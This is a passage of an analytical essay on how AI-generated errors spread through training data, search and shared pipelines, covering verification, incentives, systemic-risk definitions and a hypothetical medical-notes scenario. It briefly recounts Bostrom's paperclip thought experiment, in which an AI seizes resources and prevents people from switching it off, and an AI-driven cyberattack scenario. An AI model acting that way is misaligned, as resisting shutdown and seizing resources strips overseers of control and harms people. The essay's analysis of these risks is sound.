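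Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, reach a more optimistic result because they assume that the verifier has access to the truth. Under this assumption, repeated strict checking shrinks the model's initial error by a constant factor each round. But if training updates only part of the model, a very strict check can leave too few accepted answers and increase the error.

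For code, the verifier can be a compiler or a set of fixed quality rules. In experiments by Song and colleagues, these kept programs runnable, but accuracy still fell, since a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In the clearest failure, a model accepted a growing share of its own programs while fewer of them were correct. If a verifier accepts everything the model tends to write, the next model trains on the same mix of programs as it would with no verification.

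Even a low error rate can become a problem when new correct answers are rare. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse systems that search for new knowledge, such as proofs, and retrain on what a verifier accepts. Let m be the share of attempts that are valid and new, u the share that are invalid, and r and f the shares of each that the verifier accepts. False discoveries outnumber real ones when

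f × u > r × m

Suppose half of all attempts are invalid, and the verifier accepts every valid attempt and 1% of the invalid ones. When 20% of attempts are new and valid, it accepts 40 real discoveries for each false one. Once the easy discoveries run out and only 0.2% of attempts are new and valid, it accepts five false discoveries for every two real ones. Software that checks formal proofs accepts almost no invalid ones, so this problem is worse when another language model does the judging.

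Human preference is a different kind of check, since people may choose an answer for reasons other than truth. Yi and colleagues summarise a 2024 analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, in which people repeatedly pick the outputs they like best and the model trains on those. Eventually, the model produces only the kind of output people like most. If readers always preferred the answer that blames a worn seal for a pump fault, the answer that blames a rare casing defect would disappear from the data, even though both are true.

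### Rare facts and small languages

Curation therefore works best on errors that are obvious or easy to check, such as gibberish, wrong sums and programs that crash. The false Tarnbeck figure is harder to catch because a checker would need the annual report to reject it. A language model acting as judge could accept the figure if the model had learned it from the same thirty pages.

Filtering protects small languages less well. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample were in languages that none of their test collections covered, so they had no direct measure of how well the detectors worked in those languages. For Greenlandic, a filter might keep fluent-looking machine translations or discard some of the few pages native speakers wrote.

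Filters can also remove unusual but genuine text in English. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave its highest scores to pages on subjects such as science, so a strict cutoff leaves fewer pages on other subjects. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that losing rare data could erase minority groups from what models learn, but that researchers have not studied this well.

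## Whether developers, search companies and publishers have reason to correct the loop

Checking and filtering text costs money, so companies and individuals will do it mainly where they benefit. Developers have a good reason to stop a new model from being worse than the last one, but hardly anyone has as strong a reason to correct a single false page about an obscure subject.

### What a developer stands to lose

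The optimistic argument is that commercial pressure limits the training loop without regulation, because developers sell the models they train. If generated text in the training data makes a new model worse, customers can switch to a competitor, so the developer tests the model before release. If the scores have dropped, it can keep selling the old model, go back to an older collection of text or buy clean text from publishers.

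Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* gives a popular version of the argument. It says the major labs spend heavily on human data and licensing deals, but gives no figures. It also describes a study published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, in which adding a single real data point to a model's own output prevented collapse every time. That would make collapse very cheap to prevent, but the study used simple statistical models, and one real data point can't preserve thousands of unrelated rare facts.

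The usual reply is that a developer loses money only on errors that its tests measure or its customers notice. Suppose 20 people a year ask a chatbot about Tarnbeck's material costs, and each loses $50 by relying on the false $54.0 million figure. Together they lose $1,000, so a $100 check of the annual report would be worthwhile. But few of them will trace the loss to the chatbot. If the developer loses only $1 of revenue per wrong answer, it loses $20 in total, which is too little to justify paying for the check.

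Clean public text is also a shared resource, and nobody is charged for degrading it. A site that posts a thousand generated articles keeps the advertising revenue, while everyone who later searches the web or trains a model on it has to deal with the errors.

### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a similar problem in 1988. In a changing world, some individuals make the effort to find out what is true now, and others copy them. Copying spreads because it takes less effort, but as more individuals copy, they more often copy something out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

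Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies this to language models. Being right about a fact is worth 1, and finding it out costs c. People either pay that cost or ask a model for almost nothing, and they switch to whichever pays better. Each new model learns from what people wrote, plus some text that the previous model wrote. When some people ask and others find out for themselves,

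model's accuracy = 1 − c

If the model were more accurate than this, more people would ask it, less fresh text would reach the next model, and accuracy would fall. If it were less accurate, people would go back to finding things out. If u is the chance that a fact changes between releases, and copying is otherwise perfect, the share of training text that must be fresh is

u(1 − c) ÷ (c(1 − u))

With c at 0.3 and u at 5%, the model is right 70% of the time and 12% of the text must be fresh. The share of people who have to find things out for themselves is then 12% if models write none of the text directly, and 31% if models write 60% of it.

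The conclusion that nobody gains depends on learning for oneself lowering everyone's payoff by the same amount. When Le spread that amount evenly between 0 and 0.6 across people and let models write 30% of the text, accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. The gains went to the people whose payoff is lowered most by learning for themselves.

The average payoff rises too, to about 0.93, if users can check an answer at a loss of 0.05 and look up the truth when it is wrong. An earlier simulation, *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), also found that the paradox disappears when people can override a wrong answer in this way. But with these values, checking raises a user's payoff only while the model is wrong more than about 7% of the time, so the error rate would settle near that level instead of falling to zero.

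Le tested the copying part of the theory with OPT-125M, using invented people who moved between cities. When 40% of them moved between model generations and 30% of the training text was fresh, models that kept their predecessor's parameters gave an outdated city for 21% of people. Models trained only on fresh text did so for at most 3%. The part about incentives has not been tested on real users. It also does not include developers who pay for fresh text or check facts, and the optimistic argument relies on developers doing so.

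### Models of falling effort

Another group of models covers the case where people stop producing knowledge that others use. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who studies finance to invest picks up both, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people. An AI system that gives good personal advice makes studying less worthwhile, so less general knowledge accumulates. If the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even if no false statements spread.

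*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this collapse is unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep people learning. As Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the model also has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know directly.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, assume that AI gets worse as more people use it. In their model, two people produce something together, and each can do the work, do nothing or delegate to AI. In one example, human work takes 2 units of effort, AI work takes 1.5, and a well-made product is worth 4.5 units to each partner. AI's contribution loses 2 units of value if everyone uses AI. Half the population ends up delegating, and the average payoff falls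 from 2.5 to 2.25. Each person who delegates saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the poorer product, but their partner also loses 0.5.

In the model, AI provably lowers welfare whenever people would have done the work without it and its quality falls steeply enough that some still do the work themselves. But if the loss in quality were 0.4 instead of 2, everyone would delegate and the average payoff would rise to 2.6. The result therefore depends on the assumption that developers can't keep quality from falling.

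Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model a developer who acts for profit. The developer's model becomes outdated unless the developer pays to retrain it, and users can switch to a human forum like Stack Overflow, which is less useful when fewer people take part. Once the forum empties, the developer can put off retraining without losing many users. In their worked example, the developer profits most by retraining in 7 of 20 rounds, although retraining in every round would be best for users. Users in that example still do better than with the forum alone, but in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves them worse off than if the model had never existed. The analysis covers a single developer, and competitors would presumably force it to retrain more often.

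More frequent retraining isn't always better, though. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs partly from each other and partly from an AI system that retrains on those beliefs. If the system retrains too quickly, almost no weighting of different groups' views reliably improves on having no AI. Slower updating can help, as can several specialised systems that each learn from people close to a topic. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that new text is good, whereas in this model it already reflects the system's earlier answers. A developer that retrains often because it has a commercial interest in staying up to date can therefore still reinforce the loop.

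### What developers buy and disclose

There is some evidence that developers pay for human text. For example, Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. Other companies get training rights without a separate payment. Reddit and Meta make these rights a condition of using their services, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026).

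In one model, a platform sells work by two creators and AI output trained on that work. If the platform does not pay for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it must pay for data, it can raise the price of human work. The weaker creator then sells nothing but stays as a data supplier. Both creators earn more, but customers are worse off.

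Payment can thus keep human work available for training even after AI has taken over its market, but it doesn't necessarily reward accuracy. In the main version of Luo and colleagues' model, the platform splits the money equally, and the model doesn't include false statements. When the researchers tied payment to how much each creator's work improves the AI, creators whose data added little could drop out. A small site with rare facts might be one of them, because its pages hardly change an AI's average score.

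Outsiders can't easily tell how well commercial incentives limit the loop. *Dream machine* (2026) notes that most AI companies have not disclosed how far they filter generated text out of their training data. If a developer finds that a recent crawl has made its model worse, it has little reason to tell competitors.

### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Search companies also lose users if their results are poor. Google prohibits "scaled content abuse", the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. The rule applies to unoriginal content of little value "no matter how it's created", so it doesn't ban text just because a model generated it.

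According to Rijo's *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026), a site penalized for scaled content abuse may lose its place in search results, its income from Google's advertisements and its ability to advertise through Google. Google publishes no page threshold for the rule. Its automated system can demote a site without notice, but a site penalized by a human reviewer is notified and can appeal.

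Search traffic to mass-produced pages can drop quickly. In late 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for a startup called Causal, on topics copied from a competitor's site. Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December. Google introduced its current rule on mass-produced pages in March 2024.

Enforcement has continued in 2026. In May, Google clarified that its spam rules also cover AI-written answers in search, although PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that this added no new rules. Montti's *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (2026) describes reports that an August update targeted mass-generated pages.

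The effect on ordinary results seems modest. Search Engine Journal reports Ahrefs' estimates of how much of each page's text was generated. Among pages in Google's top ten in June 2026, the average share was 27.1% in first place and 30.9% in tenth. In a separate sample, about 49% of the pages with the least generated text were in Google's index, compared with 40% of those with at least 80% generated text. Generated pages may also be newer, giving Google less time to find them.

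These rules target worthless pages more than false ones. A site with thousands of accurate but unoriginal pages could break the rules, while a trade site with one well-written article that wrongly gives Tarnbeck's costs as $54.0 million would probably comply.

Google's AI answers, AI Overviews, are another weak point. They now appear on 43% to 48% of searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) collected answers to popular searches and broke them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims, though some of those may still be true. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so good ranking rules don't fully control which sources the answers use.

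*User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of searches about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the auditors allowed for search rank. For *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the risk that AI search feeds on its own answers. Both replied that they were always improving their methods, but neither reply included a specific commitment.

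### Publishers, volunteers and readers

Publishers gain from a correct page only if enough people visit it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined searches from March 2025. For short searches that were not questions, the odds that a user clicked a result were roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared, and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. The Overviews may not account for the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly where people need less detail anyway.

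Losing traffic hurts carefully researched articles most because they cost more to produce. Suppose a page earns $10 per thousand visits. An article that cost $200 to research makes a $100 profit from 30,000 visits but loses $50 if traffic halves. A generated article that cost $1 still makes $149 after the same drop. More than half of the pages that Xu and Iqbal found in AI Overviews carried advertising, so their owners lose income when readers stop at the answer, while Google still shows its own advertisements beside it.

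But publishers of generated articles also need traffic. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) suggests that poor search performance may explain why the generated share of new articles has stopped rising. If so, poor search performance has kept that share near half but has not reduced it.

Volunteers don't depend on advertising, but they may lose readers and interesting questions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, a 2024 paper, models competition between human and AI creators and shows that both can survive in a balanced market, but it doesn't establish that the people who remain will be the ones who check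 facts.

Readers could do the low-effort checking needed in Le's model, but few seem to use the links provided. A 2025 study summarised in *User First Intelligence* found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

### Legal duties to mark generated text

Governments can shift some of the cost of identifying generated text onto the companies that produce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated output so that software can detect it. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU gave developers longer to comply for systems already on the market. China has required labels on generated content since September 2025, including hidden labels in file metadata, and makes online platforms check for them.

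Such labels would help a developer who wants to leave generated text out of a training set, if they survive copying and editing, but they don't give anyone a reason to check whether the text is true. A correctly labelled page could still give Tarnbeck's costs as $54.0 million, and a search engine could still rank it first.

### Which loop has the stronger brake

The training loop is better protected against a general decline in quality because a single company chooses the data, sees the test results, can delay the release and loses customers if the model gets worse. In the retrieval loop, site owners, search companies and chatbot developers each control a part, while readers bear the harm from any error. Several of these parties could stop a false claim, but none gains much by doing so.

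The training loop's advantage largely disappears for a single false figure about an obscure subject. Tests before release are unlikely to cover Tarnbeck's costs, and removing a figure from a trained model is hard. A corrected web page, however, can change the next search-based answer, and Tarnbeck has reason to publish a correction if the error worries its investors. That motive exists only when a false claim harms someone who notices it and can respond. No company lost money over "vegetative electron microscopy", and a business may prefer not to correct an error that makes it look good.

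## Whether such cascades can become systemic without an agent

Most errors traced so far wasted time or misled a limited number of readers. A systemic failure is worse because it spreads across organisations and damages something that many people rely on. Financial authorities and the EU have both tried to define this more exactly, and neither definition requires a machine with its own goals.

### Four tests

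After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked how to identify systemically important banks and markets. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines a systemic event as a disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Even a large failure doesn't count if it couldn't cause that wider harm. A sharp rise in the cost of a service counts as a disruption, even if the service is still available. Small institutions can be systemically important as a group if they get into trouble at the same time.

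The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of models. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". On a strict reading, a small, cheap model could corrupt records in a thousand hospitals without creating a systemic risk under the Act. The Commission's page for *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

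The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists features that contribute to systemic risk. They include wide reach, chain reactions, damage that is hard to reverse, and speed that may outpace efforts to limit the harm. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate and "power-seeking" as separate possible sources of such risks.

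Together, these documents suggest four tests for a cascade of errors.

| Test | A cascade passes if | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | It affects many organisations besides the one where it began | AI Act |
| Common cause | Those organisations fail because of the same model, page or dataset | Financial guidance |
| Speed | The error reaches new places faster than people correct it | Code of practice |
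| Impairment | A function people rely on stops, gets worse or costs much more | Financial guidance |

The speed test can be put in numbers. If each wrong record leads to b new ones a month, and people correct a share r of the wrong records each month, then

wrong records next month = wrong records now × (1 + b − r)

and the number grows whenever b is greater than r. An error in a shared model can also reach many organisations without anyone copying it. In that case, the damage depends on how many errors the model makes each day and how many days pass before somebody notices.

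Passing all four tests is harder than meeting either definition, because the definitions cover what could happen. A system may pose a systemic risk for years before any cascade passes the tests.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book centred on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Normal Accidents*, retells the book's opening example. On the morning of a job interview, someone's coffee pot cracks and they lock their car keys inside. The neighbour's car won't start, and the bus drivers are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but together they make the person miss the interview.

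Perrow thought interactive complexity and tight coupling make such accidents likely. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* describes interactive complexity as a situation where no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. In a tightly coupled system, a process must finish within a certain time once it starts, and there is no slack to stop a problem in one part from reaching the next.

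*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Maas (2018) that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents. Maas points to the systems' complexity and opacity, the speed of their interactions, and developers who compete with one another and have aims besides safety.

The three routes for errors differ on both properties. A pipeline is tightly coupled, since each stage uses the previous stage's output, often within seconds. But this tight coupling is usually a design choice. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a check. A fixed sequence of stages is also fairly easy to understand, and it usually belongs to one organisation, so an error tends to stay within that organisation.

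The retrieval loop links so many sites, search engines and chatbots that nobody can foresee who will use a given page, but delays in publishing and indexing keep it loosely coupled. The training loop is slower still, but when a developer releases a new model, every customer who switches to it gets its errors at once.

Shared models tighten the coupling between organisations. If 500 companies build pipelines on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them, even if they never exchange data. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a trade-off in Perrow's theory, in which centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralising it does the opposite. Using several models would loosen the coupling, but only somewhat, because leading models share many of their mistakes.

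Live retrieval also speeds up the loop, which is probably why chatbots were presenting the invented disease bixonimania as real within about a month of the first posts. But a correction can spread just as fast, so whether live retrieval makes a cascade more likely depends largely on whether the correction ranks above copies of the error.

*Book Review*, a discussion of Perrow's work, points out that his theory leaves out damage that is diffuse and happens by design, such as greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels. The gradual loss of independent sources on the web is closer to that kind of damage. The theory is a better guide to the sudden failure of a model that hundreds of organisations use.

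### Why the mechanism needs no machine goals

The argument that errors could cascade this far without any machine having a goal has five steps:

1. For some inputs, a model produces false text.
2. Another model that receives this text produces output that depends on it.
3. Many organisations use the same model or sources, so the same false text reaches many of them.
4. People check only some of the text before they act on it.
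5. If they act on enough of it before anyone corrects it, a function that many people rely on gets worse.

The first two steps describe what goes into a model and what comes out, and the rest describe what people and organisations do. Someone who denies that models believe or want anything can accept all five steps. Suppose we replaced every model with a printed table listing the same output for each input. Nobody would say that the table had beliefs, but the same false figures would pass from one stage to the next, and the same people would act on them.

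Engineers already explain other cascades this way. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the examples of a power station whose failure spreads through an electrical grid and a trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses. A cascade may not need a faulty part. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the engineering discipline of system safety to AI, stresses that some accidents have no single root cause in a failed component or an operator's mistake. For example, a summariser may be instructed to leave out footnotes and a checker to test only for consistency. Even if both follow their instructions, the summary can mislead a reader if an omitted footnote marked the accounts as provisional.

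The best-known argument for catastrophic AI risk depends on the AI having a goal. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an extremely capable AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible seizes resources and prevents people from switching it off. The only reason to expect it to do either is that both would help it make more paperclips.

Error cascades don't depend on that reasoning, but they also lack the persistence a goal could provide. No stage of the Tarnbeck pipeline would hide the annual report from an auditor or resist an engineer who added a check. Such a cascade continues only while people and software keep using the bad text, so it should be easier to stop once somebody notices it.

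The argument establishes that a systemic cascade is possible, but not how likely one is. There is good evidence for each of the first three steps taken separately. The fourth is plausible, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

### Whether people are the real agents

One objection is that people choose every link in the chain. Dietterich (2018) writes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that every AI system is deployed by a human organization. A manager buys the software, an engineer leaves out a check and an editor publishes the result. On this view, "without an agent" describes only the software, and calling the outcome a cascade could excuse the people responsible.

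Perrow raised a similar objection to applying his own theory to the 2008 financial crash. The financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but in *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) denied that the crash was a normal accident, because key people knew how much risk they were creating. In his view, complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. In the same volume, Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, gave more weight to structure. They accepted that wrongdoing played a part, but concluded that preventing another such crisis would require a less complex and less tightly coupled financial system.

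The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, because the argument denies only that *machines* need goals. A hospital may choose a software supplier, the supplier may choose a model, and the model's developer may update it. Each decision can be sensible, yet nobody chooses the combination. But that becomes a weaker excuse as evidence about error propagation accumulates. A company that knows about the problem and still removes its human checks is in much the same position as Perrow's financiers.

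If people choose the links, they can also change them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions limits on how far AI is built into important functions and on how fast AI systems interact. But as with corrections to obscure web pages, the people who could make these changes are often not the ones harmed by the errors.

### Whether slack and checking absorb the errors

Another objection is that most errors disappear long before they could affect a whole sector. More than a third of the false figures that Singh and Pawar planted vanished from their pipeline without any checks. In a separate condition of their search experiment, Yu and colleagues had a model write fluent articles and then replace names and numbers with plausible false ones. Almost none of these articles reached the top ten when a language model ranked the search results. With keyword ranking, they made up 14% to 24% of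 the top ten once they were at least a third of the available pages. Even then, they accounted for at most 0.5% of the sources the answers cited.

However, each question in that experiment also had ten real web pages, so the ranker and the answering model always had a better source available. They would have no better source if the only page about Tarnbeck's material costs gave the wrong figure.

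In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations can control AI with methods from other fields, such as fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt it when some measure crosses a threshold. They expect market forces to encourage such controls, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill any gaps.

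These methods work best on failures that software can measure. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, but software has no similar signal for a false sentence in fluent prose. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a person who has to approve every decision may start approving them without scrutiny.

Their own comparison of industries gives another reason for doubt. They argue that safety and commercial success have gone together in self-driving cars, partly because people can easily trace a crash to the product. Market forces have worked less well at making social media safe, where it is very hard to show what caused a harm. A wrong figure that has passed through several models and companies is more like a social media harm than a car crash.

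### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

No documented case clearly passes all four tests. Invented references come closest, since they have spread through thousands of papers and mostly go uncorrected. But many of them probably arose separately, and nobody has shown that they have made research as a whole less reliable.

The absence of any known systemic cascade in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release is good evidence against frequent cascades but only weak evidence against rare ones. If they occurred at random about once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%, while at about once a decade it would be e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%. The evidence is weaker still if the risk has grown as more organisations have come to rely on models, or if a cascade could go unrecognised.

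### Damage that builds up slowly

Kasirzadeh gives a reason a clean record might be misleading. On the usual view of existential risk from AI, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, one sudden event ends or permanently cripples civilisation. On the *accumulative* view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large effect.

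Kasirzadeh includes "error cascades", in which other systems build on one AI's flawed output and amplify the error, among the ways disruptions can grow. On this account, a single cascade could matter even if it failed the impairment test, because it might leave people less able to deal with the next one. The loss of independent sources fits this pattern well. Yu and colleagues call a search system "structurally brittle" when its accuracy stays high while its sources become almost entirely AI-generated.

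Kasirzadeh's main scenario doesn't show that error cascades could cause a collapse by themselves, because the collapse begins with a coordinated, AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The attack comes in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses, and existing errors in AI systems make the crisis worse. Showing that no malicious actor is needed would require replacing the attack with an accidental trigger.

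Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. The second is that the accumulative view is too complex to be useful for prediction, to which Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for warning signs. This is a sensible case for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether there is a threshold beyond which society can't recover, or where it would be. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need simulations and historical data to test the idea.

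Narayanan and Kapoor agree that serious harm doesn't require a machine with its own goals. They list pollution of the information ecosystem, erosion of trust and the decline of the free press among the systemic risks. They trace these to people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, and note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers. They think such risks are unlikely to be existential, but a cascade could be systemic without coming close to ending civilisation, so their position is compatible with the five-step argument.

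Their preferred remedy is resilience, the ability to cope with problems that nobody predicted. They want governments to build it partly by preventing any one company from becoming too powerful. They originally presented resilience as a defence against catastrophes, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later clarified that it is also important for dealing with more diffuse risks. Decentralisation would help with error cascades only if the separate organisations also used models and sources that make different mistakes.

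### A scenario with shared medical notes

Suppose 400 hospitals and clinics use the same software to turn recorded consultations into written notes. Each produces 250 notes a day, for a total of 100,000. After an update to the underlying model, the software sometimes lists a drug as current when the patient has mentioned stopping it. This error affects one note in 1,000, or 100 a day. Doctors catch 70 of these when they sign the notes and miss 30. If the supplier takes 60 days to find the fault, 1,800 of the six million notes filed in that time will contain the error.

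Suppose a note written by a language model lists a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking months ago. Another model repeats the error when it summarises the patient's record before the next appointment, and a referral letter carries it into a second hospital's records. A doctor who sees it in both places may take the second as confirmation and decide against prescribing a blood thinner that the patient now needs. In a routine appointment there is time to ask the patient, but in an emergency the patient may be unconscious. This is presumably why AHRQ PSNet counts hospitals as the only tightly coupled health care organisations.

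The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of organisations use one model for their notes | Assumed |
| The model confuses past and current treatment | Liu and colleagues found that small models confused the timing of events in hospital notes, but the rate here is invented |
| Doctors miss 30% of the mistakes | Invented |
| Later models repeat the mistake | Singh and Pawar found this with financial figures |
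| Referrals carry it to other organisations | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Copies appear faster than doctors correct them | Unmeasured |
| Care gets worse across many hospitals | None |

The scenario passes the tests for spread and common cause because it assumes a shared model. After the supplier fixes the fault, b and r determine whether it passes the speed test. If each wrong record leads to 0.1 new ones a month and doctors correct 20% a month, the 1,800 wrong records fall to about 510 in a year. If the two rates are swapped, they grow to about 5,600.

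The mistake could also enter training data. Wu and colleagues note that when developers train models for health records on generated data, they typically use generated health records rather than general web text. A repeated mistake would then be diluted by less human-written text, although 1,800 notes in six million would probably have little effect.

The impairment test is the hardest to pass. Only three notes in 10,000 are wrong, so some patients could be badly hurt while the hospitals as a whole worked normally. The response could cause more disruption than the errors. If the supplier couldn't tell which notes were affected, checking all six million at two minutes each would take 200,000 hours, or 500 hours per organisation. If the hospitals also suspended the software, doctors would have to write their own notes and would see fewer patients. This disruption could count as systemic under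 the financial definition, but mainly because so many hospitals depended on one supplier. An ordinary software failure could cause some of the same disruption.

Early detection would prevent most of this, but no single hospital could easily notice the fault. The 70 mistakes that doctors catch each day average about one every six days at each hospital, which would look like an occasional slip. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. If hospitals similarly pooled their corrections, 70 reports of the same mistake would arrive on the first day.
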